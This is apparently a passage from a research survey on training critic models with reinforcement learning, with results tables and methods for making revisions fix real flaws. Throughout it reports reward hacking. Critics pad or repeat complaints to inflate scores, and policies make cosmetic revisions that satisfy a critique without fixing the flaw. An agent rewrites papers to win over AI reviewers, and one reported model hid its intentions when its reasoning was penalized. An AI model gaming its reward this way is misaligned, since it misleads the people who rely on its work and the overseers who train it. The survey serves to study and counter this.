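The first two rewards behave alike because, among critiques of the same answer, they differ only by a constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The same applies to the reward in *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images. It gives +1 for a critique that leads to a wrong answer being corrected, −1 for one that leads to a right answer being made wrong, and 0 otherwise, so that generic feedback earns nothing. But if seven of eight critiques leave a right answer unchanged and one makes it wrong, the average is −0.125, and GRPO gives each of the seven a positive advantage, about +0.38 after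 it divides by the group's standard deviation, so this part of the reward still reinforces harmless generic feedback on right answers.

Xi and colleagues therefore train judgement first. In stage one, the critic earns only the verdict reward. In stage two, it earns

revision reward + 0.2 × verdict reward,

with a penalty for drifting from the critic that stage one produced. The table gives accuracy after one revision with Qwen2.5-7B in both roles. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

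| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Right verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | |
| Supervised training only | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

The average gain over the first answer was 9.0 points, compared with 5.1 for CTRL. Almost all of the 9.0-point gain came from MATH and GSM8K. The critic also raised accuracy on problem sets it wasn't trained on, from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and from 19.4% to 21.4% on the much harder TheoremQA.

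Better verdicts account for only part of the improvement. When a verifier supplied the true verdict, so that the critic only had to give advice, the Critique-RL critic still led to more accurate revisions than the other critics did. Learning to judge seems to have improved its advice too.

Combining the rewards matters more than training in two stages. With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping stage one and using the combined reward from the start gave 47.6%, while stopping after stage one gave 45.9%. Each stage ran for 500 steps, so the shorter versions may have scored lower partly because they had less training.

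### How much the verdict reward can do alone

RefCritic also combines the rewards, but it pays for a successful revision only when the first answer was wrong and the critic said so. The policy writes eight revisions after each critique, and the critic's reward is

verdict reward + λ × share of the eight revisions that are right.

This removes the reward for a false alarm that the policy ignores. Because the extra revisions are expensive, Tang and colleagues trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps and then with λ = 1 for 300. To isolate the revision reward, they also continued with λ = 0 for comparison. The policy and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-14B:

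| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then 600 steps with the verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Supervised training on critiques with correct verdicts brought only 0.6 points on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward alone then brought 4.6 of the 6.2 points gained, although that reward does not depend on a revision. During reinforcement learning, the critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500, so it probably learned to check solutions in detail, which also gave it more to say about them. A critic that works through a problem may also find the answer, and its critique may then give a solution instead of a diagnosis. Tang and colleagues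 screened the supervised examples for leaked solutions, but the reward does not discourage leaks.

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points here. With a stronger reasoning model in both roles, it added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two sets. In Critique-RL, by contrast, the verdict reward alone brought only 1.7 of the 4.4 points gained from reinforcement learning on MATH. The revision reward's value may depend on how much the critic reasons before it reaches a verdict.

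### When a judge replaces the verifier

Verdict and revision rewards both require a verifier. For essays, summaries and open questions, a judge must decide whether the revision is better. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes five revisions after each critique. A judge compares each revision with the original answer, scoring 1 if it prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The critique's reward is the average score. The judge makes each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time so that their order does not affect the result.

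They call this method RCO and compared it with a more obvious one, in which a judge reads two critiques and the critic learns to write the kind the judge prefers. The critic was Llama 3 8B, and five Llama models of different sizes served as policies. GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original 84.3% of the time with RCO and 75.8% with an untrained critic. Training the critic on the judge's preferences lowered the rate to 72.9%.

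RCO's advantage also held on tasks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, the policies reached 71.0% after revising with RCO's critiques and 60.8% with the alternative method's. Human evaluators rated the alternative method's critiques above the untrained critic's, but those critiques didn't lead to better revisions. The evaluators found them thorough but often vague, while RCO's critiques more often included steps the policy could follow. Yu and colleagues also tried six different judges. Five gave similar results, including the untrained critic itself, and only the least accurate judge did clearly worse.

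A preferred revision still does not prove the critique helped, and a sound critique can fail if the policy cannot carry it out. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a larger critic can make critiques harder for the policy to follow. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one and kept the policy at 8 billion, a judge rated the critiques slightly higher, but the policy followed them less closely.

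In one example, the policy had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its plot and characters. The smaller critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and the policy did both. The larger critic asked for a redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge gave this critique 9.00 out of 10, compared with 8.33 for the smaller critic's, but the policy carried out only fragments of it. The policy scored 3.50 for following the larger critic's suggestions and 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

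Kim and colleagues therefore give the judge the instruction, the original text, the critique and the revision together. The judge rates four things:

- whether the critique names a real and important weakness
- whether the policy followed it
- whether the targeted aspect improved
- whether the critique and the revision stayed true to the instruction

After rating the conditions, the judge gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which becomes the critic's reward. The judge decides this score without a formula, so a low rating on one condition does not guarantee a low reward.

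In a test of how much the critiques helped, Qwen3-8B revised the same WritingBench texts with different feedback. The texts averaged 72.33 out of 100 before revision.

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every text | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B, a much larger untrained critic | +1.49 |
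| Critic trained on the quality of its critiques alone | +1.90 |
| Critic trained on the quality of the revision alone | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

A bare request to revise would have produced about a third of the best critic's gain. The rest depended on the critique fitting the text, since the same critic's critiques did not help when they were paired with the wrong texts. The larger critic's feedback beat the bare request by only half a point.

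### Retraining the critic as the policy changes

A critic that suits a policy may no longer suit it after the policy trains further. It may keep explaining faults that the policy no longer makes, or avoid advice that was once too difficult for the policy to follow. Kim and colleagues train the two models in turn for three rounds. In each round, they first train the critic against the current policy. They then train the policy to prefer its revisions to its original texts, using only pairs in which a judge that has not read the critique prefers the revision.

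After training, the policy wrote better first drafts. Its WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with a TAIScore critic trained once, and to 76.72 when training alternated between the critic and the policy. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human evaluators preferred the alternating version's text on 36 and the other version's on 5. Retraining the critic may not explain all of this difference, because the policy in the alternating version also wrote new drafts and revisions in every round, while the other policy trained in a single stage. A run with three rounds of policy training and a fixed critic would separate these effects.

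*RLAC* (2025) offers some support from programming. Its critic proposes tests that a program might fail, and an external check determines whether it does. The policy's pass rate leveled off at 92.1% with a fixed critic, whose tests had become minor variations on earlier ones. It reached 93.3% when the critic was trained alongside the policy.

### Critics that game their own reward

Human critiques offer another standard when no verifier exists. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models that read two responses, critique both and choose the better one. Training usually rewards such a model for choosing the response that people preferred. With only two options, the model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and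 a specialized seven-billion-parameter model in 44%.

Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the critic's reward when its critique agrees with one written by a person. Another model extracts the main points from each critique and counts the matches. They first measured agreement by recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. An extra complaint can raise recall but never lower it, so the critic learned to make more complaints. Its reward increased while its benchmark performance fell.

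They then used the F1 score, which also takes account of precision, the share of the critic's points that match the human's:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the human made two points and the critic makes ten, including those two, recall is 1 but precision is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33. The critic gets the bonus only if F1 is above 0.5, so listing as many complaints as possible no longer works.

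After longer training, the critic learned another way to inflate its score, by repeating the same complaint many times. Suppose it makes three points, one of which matches one of the human's two. Precision is then 1/3, recall 1/2 and F1 0.4. If it states the matching point four times and each repeat counts, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57, which earns the bonus. Wang and colleagues then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first. They also gave no bonus when the critic chose the wrong response. Without that rule, agreement with the human critiques stopped improving late in training.

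Human critiques are expensive, so only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples had one. For the rest, a separate model predicted the bonus. That model's training had to continue alongside the critic's because its predictions became less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

The bonus modestly improved the critic's choices, raising its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The second figure is the average of the seven published scores, although the paper gives it as 64.8%. The critiques improved more clearly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro edited programs using only the critic's comments, the pass rate on HumanEval+ was 87.2% with the bonus and 82.3% without it. The critic trained without the bonus relied more on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

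A small test suggests that a human critique helps by making other critiques easier to judge. On 49 critiques that Wang and colleagues labeled by hand, GPT-5 mini judged 49% correctly when it assessed them directly and 86% when it compared their main points with a human critique. Kim and colleagues have no human critique to compare with, so their reward depends on direct assessment. As a check, they had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of their revisions with the same instructions. When both judges ranked one critique above another, they agreed on which was better 78% of the time. This makes it less likely that the critic learned one judge's quirks, but both judges could share a bias.

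Training a critic doesn't always lead to gaming. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticize each step of its own reasoning and found no sign that it had learned to approve or reject everything. The model marked 23% of steps as wrong, close to the estimated true share of 19.1%, though a similar overall rate doesn't show that it marked the right steps.

### Trained critics, larger critics and other policies

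Three of these experiments compare a trained critic with an untrained general model that is larger or was stronger at the time:

| Test | First answer | Revision without a critique | General model as critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.9% | Not tested | 10.7% (GPT-4o) | 11.8% (CTRL, 32B) |
| GSM8K | 42.1% | 54.4% | 76.1% (Llama 3 70B) | 71.0% (RCO, 8B) |
| WritingBench | 72.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 (gpt-oss-120B) | 75.1 (TAIScore, 8B) |

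Training a critic can make up for a large difference in size, but not always. For RCO, the result depends on the measure. GPT-4 picked the revision 84.3% of the time after critiques from the trained 8-billion-parameter model and 82.2% of the time after critiques from the 70-billion-parameter one. On mathematics problems with known answers, however, the larger critic was about five points ahead. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, so these comparisons do not show that a small trained critic would beat a current general model.

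None of the experiments measures how much a trained critic's explanations help beyond its verdicts. Researchers could test this by having the policy revise after seeing only "correct" or "incorrect". The test matters most for Critique-RL, whose critic became much better at judging answers. The method's lead might come partly from verdicts that keep the policy from changing correct answers.

A critic trained with one policy can help another, but less reliably. The CTRL critic was trained only with Qwen2.5-Coder. With GPT-4o as the policy, one round of critique and revision raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, and five rounds raised it to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o reached 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the same critic before training.

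Kim and colleagues tested whether a critic works best with the policy it was trained for. They trained three critics from the same starting model, each for a different policy, and used their critiques to train Qwen3-8B. Its WritingBench score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, by 2.75 with one trained for Qwen3-4B, and by 2.29 with one trained for Llama 3.2 3B. The mismatched critics therefore produced most of the matched critic's gain. But gpt-oss-120B, used without critic training, produced a gain of 3.08 under the same procedure, more than either mismatched critic. The comparison also lacks an untrained critic of the same size as the trained ones, so it is unclear whether training a critic for a different policy was better than not training it.

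## How a model can satisfy a critique without fixing the flaw

A policy can exploit a flawed reward by answering complaints in form only, just as a critic can by padding or repeating them. Suppose the complaint is that a claim in an essay lacks a source. The policy could cite a source that supports the claim, or it could cite a paper on some other subject, which would leave the claim unsupported. The second edit is a cosmetic revision, one that satisfies the complaint as worded but doesn't fix the flaw.

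If the reward depends on whether the complaint still applies, training encourages any edit that stops it from applying, including cosmetic ones. The critique also indicates which edits might work. In code, a cosmetic revision might add a special case to a median function for the one list that the critique mentions.

### How a lenient judge pays for cosmetic revisions

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the choice of reward can matter. Suppose the policy repairs the flaw in 20% of its revisions, makes only a cosmetic change in 50%, and changes nothing relevant in the other 30%. The reward could come from a judge that checks only whether its own complaint still applies, or from an independent test of the flaw itself.

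| Revision | Share of revisions | Passes the judge | Passes the independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real repair | 20% | 95% | 95% |
| Cosmetic | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| No change | 30% | 5% | 5% |

The judge rewards 60.5% of all revisions, and 66% of those (40% of all revisions) are cosmetic. The independent test rewards 23% of all revisions, and only 11% of those are cosmetic.

The choice between the judge and the independent test also determines whether GRPO encourages or discourages cosmetic revisions. A revision's average advantage is its chance of passing minus the average pass rate. With the judge, a cosmetic revision has an average advantage of 0.80 − 0.605 = +0.195, so training makes cosmetic revisions more common. With the independent test, the advantage is 0.05 − 0.23 = −0.18, so training makes them less common.

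Even this judge scores real repairs higher than cosmetic revisions, but only by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.90 under the independent test. Once the policy stops returning unchanged answers, cosmetic revisions therefore become less common, but slowly. If real repairs are also harder to write, the policy may produce few of them to learn from.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge's score has three parts:

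judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a flawed reward, occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. Noise tends to average out over many revisions, but bias does not, so training can exploit it. In the invented example, the bias is the judge's tendency to accept edits that touch on the complaint as if they resolved it. The example only partly fits the definition, because training also makes real repairs more common at first.

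A model can also resolve a complaint about a claim by deleting the claim. *RLDE* (2026), which trains models to edit documents, uses the term "deletion degeneracy" for a failure of policies that optimize surface measures of readability with no firm requirement to preserve meaning. Deleting an unsupported claim removes the flaw and is sometimes the right edit. But if the essay needed the claim, a judge that checks only whether the complaint still applies will not detect the loss.

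### Essays that judges and readers scored differently

A judge's scores can diverge from human scores even when nobody trains the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, using a rubric that covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style. The author then rewrote the essay in response. They repeated this for five rounds on each of 23 essays by real applicants. Three human annotators then scored each version by the same rubric, without seeing the feedback, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

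When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, the judge and the annotators gave the originals similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the annotators did, and in the last round the annotators' scores fell. Both sets of scores kept rising on only one of the rubric's four parts, conventions. On the other three, the annotators either saw no further improvement after the first rewrite or saw the essays get worse. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the annotators' scores also rose in the later rounds.

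The shared conversation seems to have caused much of the gap. When a copy of the judge scored each essay without the history, its scores stayed close to the annotators'. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same ways. A simpler explanation would be that the judge rewards essays for following its advice, but then its scores should also have been too high when it saw more of the history than the author did. However, each condition had only 23 essays, so the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence.

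This loop contained no weight updates, and nothing in it selected the essays that scored best. Reinforcement learning adds both.

### Papers rewritten to please AI reviewers

A loop that keeps only the best-scoring revisions is closer to training. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built one around AI reviews of more than 500 unpublished papers on machine learning and related fields. For each paper, an AI agent read the reviews, listed the complaints, and chose from more than twenty ways of changing the presentation. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the description of the method without changing the facts, but it could not touch the data, figures, equations or results. After each round of edits, up to a maximum of eight, the paper received three new reviews, and the agent kept the new version only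 if those reviews were more favorable.

| Reviewer | Score before | Score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

The average gain was 1.21 points out of 10. Random variation between reviews explains little of it, because the scores from repeated reviews of one paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points. Better prose is also a weak explanation, because the agent kept 49.3% of the rounds in which it repositioned the paper against earlier work but only 27.8% of those in which it polished sentences.

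An agent can gain points without trying to game the reviewer. On a subset of papers reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4, the full method gained 1.53 points. An agent that revised for the same number of rounds, but without adversarial instructions or a strategy matched to each complaint, gained 0.90. A single rewrite after one review gained 0.33.

Yang and colleagues follow one paper as its score rises from 3 to 6. The first review listed six complaints. After the agent's edits, three were gone and the other three were milder. The reviewer had objected that the paper used only two datasets. The agent described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the later review listed that phrase among the paper's strengths, although it still included a softer complaint about the narrow scope. The reviewer had also objected to the lack of a comparison with related measures. The agent added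 a paragraph on why one such comparison was impractical, and the complaint became less severe. The agent also deliberately added some limitations of its own to the paper, and the two new weaknesses in the later review matched them.

They count none of the six complaints as resolved, which may be too strict. One complaint was that the paper had no analysis of computational cost, and the agent added one to the discussion. The agent was also allowed to tone down overstated claims, which is the right response to a complaint about overstatement. The edits also changed more than presentation. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and judged that the scientific content had stayed the same in only 20. Their ratings of how well the content was preserved averaged 1.93 out of 2 for the experimental setup, but only 0.97 for the main claims. Some of the gain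 may therefore come from changes to what the papers claimed, which could have made them better or worse.

Revision also increased praise more reliably than it softened criticism. The reviewers' account of a paper's strengths became more favorable in 86.1% of rounds, while their criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. Criticism got harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose. A policy rewarded for the overall score could learn to promote an answer's merits instead of addressing complaints.

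The effect was much smaller in a second study, *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026). One model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited 984 papers from a language-technology venue for ten rounds. The reviews included scores from 1 to 5. As a baseline, the same model reviewed the unedited papers ten more times.

| Instructions to the editor | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
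|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% |
| No explicit ban on deeper changes | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Anything, including invented results | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, but 27% rose with no edits at all, so the editing accounts for about nine percentage points. The effect was larger for papers that the venue had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell. Allowing the model to invent results brought no statistically significant gain across all papers, perhaps because it seldom did so. The model mostly added to the description of the methods.

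Hatzel and colleagues did not have people review the edited papers, so some of the clarifications and reorganizations may have been real improvements. Their loop also kept every permitted edit, even when the score didn't rise, whereas the agent in the other study discarded versions that scored worse. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the results. It also makes the other study's larger effect more relevant to training, because reinforcement learning also favors the revisions that score best.

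### What happens when training changes the weights

Much less evidence comes from policies whose weights were trained against written criticism. The closest experiment is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts that a good answer should include. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The policy answered once and never saw the rubric, so this was not a revision loop, but it shows what happens when a policy trains against a judge that checks specific written points.

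Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly begun to receive credit. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked whether the policy deserved it. The table gives the share of new credits that all three rejected:

| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
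| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weaker judge kept gaining reward after the stronger models' scores had leveled off. Its score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in undeserved credit on medical questions.

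The undeserved credits look a lot like cosmetic revisions. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. Similarly, a lenient judge accepts an irrelevant citation because it is the right kind of content, even though it doesn't meet the requirement.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics left things out. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2%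 of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% for avoiding something. This imbalance would explain why the answers grew longer and made more false claims, although the paper does not prove that it caused the decline. Critiques that mostly ask for additions could have the same effect.

Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish press report, describes a case from a frontier model. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model piled up warnings and qualifications because it was rewarded for them under a scheme meant to encourage honesty. The model also wrote comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment. A model can easily add qualifications even when it isn't uncertain,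 just as it can add citations that don't support its claims. The report gives no figures for how common the behavior was.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports an analogous case, in which penalizing "bad thoughts" in a model's written reasoning left most of the misbehavior in place and taught the model to hide its intentions.

### Gaming a judge that gives only a score

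Verdicts are not necessarily safer than critiques. The policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues received only a number and no written critique, yet still found its judge's weak points through trial and error. If a lenient judge sets the reward, leaving out the critique may slow the gaming but does not remove the incentive to game the judge.

A critique could also reduce gaming by making real repairs easier, since a policy that cannot identify the flaw has fewer real repairs to learn from. In the invented example, the judge rewards real repairs more than cosmetic ones. If critiques raised the share of real repairs from 20% to 50% and lowered the share of cosmetic revisions to 20%, only 25% of rewarded revisions would be cosmetic, even with the same lenient judge.

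With a written critique, people can also compare the complaint, the original and the revision to check whether the edit addresses the flaw. It is much harder to tell what the judge rewarded from only a score that rose from 4 to 6. The studies of gaming depended on written records. Yang and colleagues could trace six complaints through the edits because the reviewer had written them down, and Mahmoud and colleagues used the judges' written explanations to help sort their mistakes.

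None of these studies directly tests whether critiques or verdicts lead to more gaming. Song and colleagues trained the same policy with critiques and with one-sentence verdicts, but they used a verifier to set the reward and measured accuracy. A direct test would give one policy critiques and another only verdicts, and reward both with the same fallible judge. People would then count the cosmetic revisions without knowing the condition or the judge's score. The test would also need a condition in which the judge has not read the critique, since the harm could come from either the policy or the judge reading it.

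### Letting a verifier set the reward

The most direct safeguard is to put the critique in the policy's prompt and let a verifier set the reward. Klissarov and colleagues do this, as do Song and colleagues on puzzles and mathematics. A revision that satisfies the critique then earns no reward unless the answer also passes the verifier. Indirect evidence suggests that these policies learn more than cosmetic revision. Song and colleagues used two methods to carry the benefit of critiques over to first answers. These methods more than doubled accuracy on new logic puzzles, where wording that merely satisfies a critique would not have helped.

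Programming tasks also need hidden tests, such as the private tests Gehring and colleagues use, because a critique or an error report may reveal the visible ones. Suppose a wrong program gives the right output for 70% of possible inputs. It has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of passing all of five randomly chosen hidden tests, and less than a 0.1% chance (0.7²⁰) of passing all of twenty.

This calculation assumes that the tests sample all kinds of input. If every hidden test of the median function used a list of odd length, the original faulty function would pass them all. Tests can also miss side effects. A revision that sorts with `xs.sort()` can return the right median every time, so it will pass any test that checks only the returned value. But unlike `sorted(xs)`, `xs.sort()` reorders the caller's list, which may break another part of the program.

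In mathematics and logic, the verifier usually doesn't check the reasoning. In the Knights and Knaves revision, the model announced a contradiction test but didn't carry it out. The revision addressed the critique only cosmetically, but it earned the full reward because its final answer was right.

A verifier therefore shifts the risk to flaws that its tests do not cover. In the invented example, suppose a fifth of the complaints concern such flaws, and that every revision passes 95% of the time in those cases. Cosmetic and unchanged revisions then pass 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23% of the time overall. Cosmetic revisions make up 31% of those rewarded instead of 11%, and another 18% change nothing relevant, so about half leave the flaw in place. A loop that stops when the tests pass would often never reach a critique of such flaws, because the first answer would already have passed.

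Developers can add a test whenever they notice a gap in the existing ones. But training samples a very large number of revisions and reinforces those that pass, including any that pass only because of a gap nobody has noticed.

### Using a judge that has not seen the critique

Essays and open questions have no verifier, so the reward must come from a judge. A judge that has not seen the critique cannot simply check whether the complaint still applies. In the essay experiment, scores from the copy of the judge without the conversation history stayed close to the human scores. Kim and colleagues, who train a critic to suit the policy, already use such a judge to choose the revisions they train the policy on.

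Withholding the critique from the judge is not enough if the judge has the same weaknesses as the critic. In the two studies of scientific papers, the AI reviewers reviewed each new version afresh and still gave higher scores, probably because the same model with the same instructions tends to look for the same things. The history-free judge of the essays also faced an easier test, since it only measured the results and no edit responded to its feedback. If training had used its scores as the reward, the policy might have learned to exploit it too.

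Having a different model review the revision helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues found that rewritten papers gained an average of 1.42 points from the model that had guided the edits, but the same papers gained only 0.88 from a different model. The two Claude models shared more of their weaknesses with each other than with GPT-5-mini. Papers revised to suit GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

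A judge that has not been shown the complaint can also miss a real repair, as often happened when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a judge compare whole answers. It would therefore make sense to require both a check that the specific flaw is gone and a separate assessment of the whole answer. For complaints about missing evidence, part of the first check could be mechanical. For example, if the critic asks for another experiment and the revision contains no new results, the request has not been met, even if the discussion has been reworded.

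Training can also vary what the judge checks. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the policy doesn't keep optimizing the same list. *RubricArmor*'s own method repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Neither method can reward a quality that is missing from every version of the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when training has stopped helping. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. With the weaker judge, the reward gave no such signal and kept rising until the end of training, or nearly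 the end. They tested the measure only with rubrics, but a version with critiques in the prompt would be easy to build.

### Having people check the named flaw

The most direct evidence on whether revisions fix the flaw comes from board games. In *COBG*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on 180,000 player reviews and a second model to revise rulebooks. They had this reviser, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash revise published rules to fix 165 flaws that players had complained about. Designers and experienced players, who did not know which model had written which revision, judged whether each one resolved the complaint without introducing a new contradiction. The judges set aside 15 flaws that they could not assess without playing. By majority vote, the trained reviser succeeded in 46% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 31% and Gemini 3.1 Flash in 28%.

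Even the best model failed in more than half of its revisions, although each model had received a description of the flaw. The figures do not separate revisions that left the flaw in place from those that fixed it but caused a new problem, so the share of cosmetic revisions is unknown. The reviser had learned from examples of repaired rulebooks rather than from a judge's reward, so these failures also don't show what a model would learn from such a reward.

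In an automatic check on a different set of rulebooks, with planted flaws, the pass rate depended heavily on the question put to the judge. The trained critic preferred GPT-5.4's revision to the flawed version in 93.7% of cases, but judged only 13.0% of the revisions free of flaws. Rewarding any improvement would therefore have accepted nearly every revision. Requiring a flawless rulebook would have been very strict, since the critic judged only a third of published rulebooks flawless. The human readers answered whether the specific flaw was gone and nothing new was wrong, a standard that falls between these two and is closer to what a revision should achieve.

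Revisions selected by a critic are not always cosmetic. Li and colleagues also ran a loop in which the trained critic both named the flaws and decided whether to accept a revision, which seems open to gaming. Blind readers still preferred the final rulebook to the first version in 74% of 50 games. It may have helped that the critic compared whole rulebooks instead of only checking whether its own complaint had been addressed. The loop also ran for at most three rounds and never updated the reviser's weights, so it put far less pressure on the reviser to game the critic than training would.

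Human checks also have limits. The three readers agreed only moderately (0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). According to Xataka, Anthropic reviewed its training environments after the trouble with Mythos Preview and found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about real problems as false alarms. More than 10% of the environments had a fault.

People cannot check every revision in a training run, but they can check a random sample of the rewarded ones. In the invented example, 66% of the revisions that the lenient judge rewards are cosmetic, compared with 11% of those that the independent test rewards. A sample of 100 would give either figure to within about 10 percentage points, enough to tell which kind of reward the policy is training on.
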